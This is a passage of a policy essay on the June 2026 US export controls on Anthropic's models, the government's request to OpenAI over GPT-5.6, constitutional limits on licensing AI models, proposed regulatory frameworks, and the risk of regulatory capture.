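The legal basis for the restrictions was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China. The department did not identify any such use of Fable or Mythos, and its restrictions also applied to people from every other country. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

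Even if the models were controlled technology, using one may not count as exporting it. Export rules apply inside the United States when someone releases technology or source code to a foreigner. A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Rozenshtein suggests it could instead argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology if they help someone build tools for cyberattacks. He finds the department's claim of authority plausible on its face, but notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests the law was not already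 clear.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the order a week later, before any court had decided the question. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from the statute that normally governs judicial review of agencies, so a challenger has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

The government eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let selected trusted organisations use Mythos, including their foreign employees, and gave Anthropic's foreign employees access too, according to Reddie (2026). On 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. He reserved the right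 to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, DW reported.

Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

It is hard to judge how much danger the order prevented. Anthropic says every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. If so, attackers lost very little when Fable went offline. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government has not published an evaluation that contradicts it. Anthropic also says researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

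### A request that OpenAI accepted

The government treated OpenAI more gently. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

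OpenAI opened a limited preview on 26 June. It planned to admit 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* found it unclear how customers could qualify. According to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Altman said that he supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

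After further tests by CAISI and meetings with officials, OpenAI announced a general release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

The request cited no law, and OpenAI could formally have refused it. But two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reportedly refused a request and then lost the use of its two best models within hours. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, said companies now knew the bureau had "tools" at its disposal if they avoided the voluntary system (S&P Global, 2026). A developer that heard this would find it risky to decline a request.

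### A binding limit without a rule

The order against Anthropic was binding, but it fell short on most of Fuller's conditions for the rule of law. It applied to one company's models, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyberattack capabilities. The department kept the letter private until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. The letter gave no details of the security concern, so other developers could not tell from it which safeguards would be enough.

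It also was not based on a stable public rule, which Raz required for orders about particular cases. The closest rule concerned military intelligence. Officials had promised no compulsory licensing in the executive order ten days earlier.

Kessler told Congress that his bureau had not needed formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licences. He said the bureau had acted on its own evaluation of the risk, but he pointed to CAISI when asked about the analysis. Nobody outside the government could tell who had assessed the bypass or against what standard.

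Officials have a reasonable defence. If the bypass was as serious as Sacks claimed, each extra day gave attackers another chance to use it. Congress had given officials no better power, and publishing the technique would have helped those attackers. Bostrom's argument for executive discretion applies to officials as well as to chief executives, and in this case they acted faster than any legislature could have.

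That defence justifies speed and some secrecy, but it doesn't explain why the government gave no standard. Officials could have kept the technique secret and still announced how serious a bypass must be before they withdraw a model. Developers could then have tested their models against that standard before release. Instead, they learned that officials might intervene against very capable models, and that OpenAI, which had briefed the administration early, received milder treatment. That gives developers a reason to stay on good terms with officials, but doing so may not make their models safer.

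In October, the Trump administration had still not published its testing framework, and it was unclear which models the framework covered, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System*. Under the voluntary White House accord, the companies now plan to hire their outside auditors by the end of 2026 and convene the oversight committee by 31 January 2027, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports.

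### What the Constitution would require of a licence

Congress could replace these improvised powers with a law requiring every frontier developer to get a licence before releasing a model. American courts would examine such a law closely, starting with the First Amendment, which makes it hard for the government to require permission before someone speaks.

The closest precedent also involved export controls. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring a licence to publish encryption code online. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the rule was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the opinion carries little formal weight.

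Judges have not settled whether a model's answers are speech. In Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, the judge declined at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The government could also argue that a licence based on a model's ability to design a pathogen regulates what the model can do rather than opinions. That argument seems strong for narrow tests of dangerous skills, but it would be much weaker for a test of "harmful manipulation", one of the five kinds of risk in the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), because officials would then be judging how a model persuades people.

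If courts treated models as speech, licensing might still be possible with strict procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state system for approving films. It held that a censor must go to court promptly and prove its case, and may hold up a film only briefly in the meantime.

Other parts of the Constitution affect how a regulator could act:

- Due process normally entitles a company to notice and a hearing before the government takes its property. In emergencies the hearing can come afterwards, as the Supreme Court accepted in 1908 when Chicago's inspectors wanted to destroy spoiled poultry.
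- Courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims power over a large part of the economy. An export statute that never mentions access to AI models is a weak foundation for licensing all of them.
- In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the financial regulator could not impose fines for fraud in its own tribunal, because the accused had a right to a jury. An American AI regulator might therefore have to sue for large fines, which the European Commission can impose directly.

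None of these rules clearly forbids a licence. They favour a specific statute, a narrow test of danger and quick access to a judge, all of which a developer worried about arbitrary decisions by officials would also want.

### Limits that also bind the regulator

ARI's blueprint comes closest to this pattern. It would cover developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100m on training in the past year. The emergency orders it proposes could halt development, internal use or release, or recall a model already in service.

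Besides the 72-hour limit described earlier, ARI proposes a fixed limit on how long an order can stay in force while a court considers a government request to extend it. If the court had not ruled by then, the order would lapse. This would prevent a slow court from keeping a harmless model off the market for months, but it could also allow a dangerous model onto the market before the court ruled.

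A short order can reasonably rest on weaker evidence than a long one. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an order costs a developer and its customers $100m a day and could prevent $200bn of harm. The order is worthwhile if

**chance of danger > days × $100m / $200bn**

For three days the chance has to exceed 0.15%, and for 18 days, 0.9%. This assumes the order lasts long enough for the developer to fix the problem. Anthropic's fix took more than two weeks, so officials would often have to return to court with better evidence.

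If ARI's procedure had applied in June 2026, the government would have had to go before a judge by the evening of Monday 15 June. The government would have needed substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and Anthropic could have shown that weaker models found the same flaws. The judge might have restored access within days. But if the case had taken two weeks, customers would have waited almost as long as they actually did, though they would have known the reason.

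A judge also needs a standard for severity. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting one for bypasses of a model's safeguards, with four questions:

1. How far does the bypass take an attacker beyond existing tools?
2. How many kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How much work does it take to turn it into a real attack?
4. How easily could someone else find it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first question because other models could do the same work. A regulator could publish scores that lead to a warning, a deadline for repair or a recall, while keeping the techniques secret. It should set those scores itself, because the companies drafting the scale will be subject to the results.

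Six House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The bill relies on ordinary rulemaking. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), an under secretary at the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and license and oversee the outside verifiers. The department could adjust the threshold of 10²⁶ operations by rule. State attorneys general could choose to receive reports of safety incidents.

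Rulemaking binds both the department and developers reasonably well. The department would normally have to publish a draft, consider comments and give reasons, and then follow the rule until amending it. Developers could challenge the rule in court. Rulemaking would be too slow for a danger that needs an immediate response, so it works best alongside an emergency power.

Anthropic's draft bill requires a judge's decision before enforcement, even in urgent cases. This protects developers better than ARI's plan does, but it leaves the model in use while the judge decides.

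Australia's plan to write six duties into law is less developed. Mills reports that on 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare break-in and announced a new AI safety regulator. The regulator would be able to impose penalties, but the government had not settled their size. The duties would still apply to every covered developer, which improves on a private letter. The rights of appeal and deadlines in the eventual bill will determine whether the duties also restrain the regulator.

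| Power | What the authority could do | What would restrain it |
|---|---|---|
| Export letter of June 2026 | Require a licence immediately | Limited court review, no deadline and no published standard |
| ARI's blueprint | Set standards, and halt or recall a model in an emergency | A 72-hour limit, an evidence test and a court |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Ask a judge to stop a release or use | A stated level of harm, and a judge who decides first |
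| FRONTIER Act | Set minimum requirements by rule | Public comment, written reasons and court review |
| Australia's plan | Penalise breaches of six duties | Undecided until there is a bill |

### Who might capture the regulator

A regulator can follow every procedure and still serve the industry it oversees rather than the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain the regulation they want, because a few companies gain a great deal from it while everyone else loses only a little. Frontier AI has fewer companies than most industries, and they know much more than the officials who examine them.

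The June episode shows how quickly officials can come to depend on a developer. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions while CAISI tested GPT-5.6. To get its models back, Anthropic offered to put staff beside government evaluators and to give the government a large amount of computing power for testing. These offers probably improved the tests, but an evaluator who angered a developer might lose the help needed for the next one.

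This dependence is hard to avoid because public authorities have much less money than large developers. According to S&P Global, the export-control bureau was spending $122m on enforcement and asking Congress for $301m. A developer with annual revenue of $40bn takes in $122m in a little over a day.

ARI proposes several defences. Developers would pay for outside examinations through a fund run by the regulator, examiners would rotate between companies, and rules would limit their ability to take jobs at developers they had examined. The regulator would have to do some examinations in every field itself, to keep the skill needed to check the private ones. Congress would set the list of risks in the statute. Officials could add to the list, but one who favoured developers could not quietly drop a risk such as cyberattacks.

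Preventing capture by politicians requires other defences. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, and the company was fighting that decision in court when the export letter arrived. Pentagon head Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of hostility, because Amazon's report gave them a separate reason. But without published criteria, neither Anthropic nor the public could check whether they had. Greg Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies.

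Rules on examiners' careers would do little to stop a president who wanted to punish a developer. Requiring the government to show a judge evidence within three days would help more, as would requiring it to issue the same order to every developer with the same test result.

ARI would also end the scheme after nine years unless Congress renewed it. That would let Congress replace a regulator that had been captured, but developers would know the date years in advance and could lobby Congress to let the limits expire.
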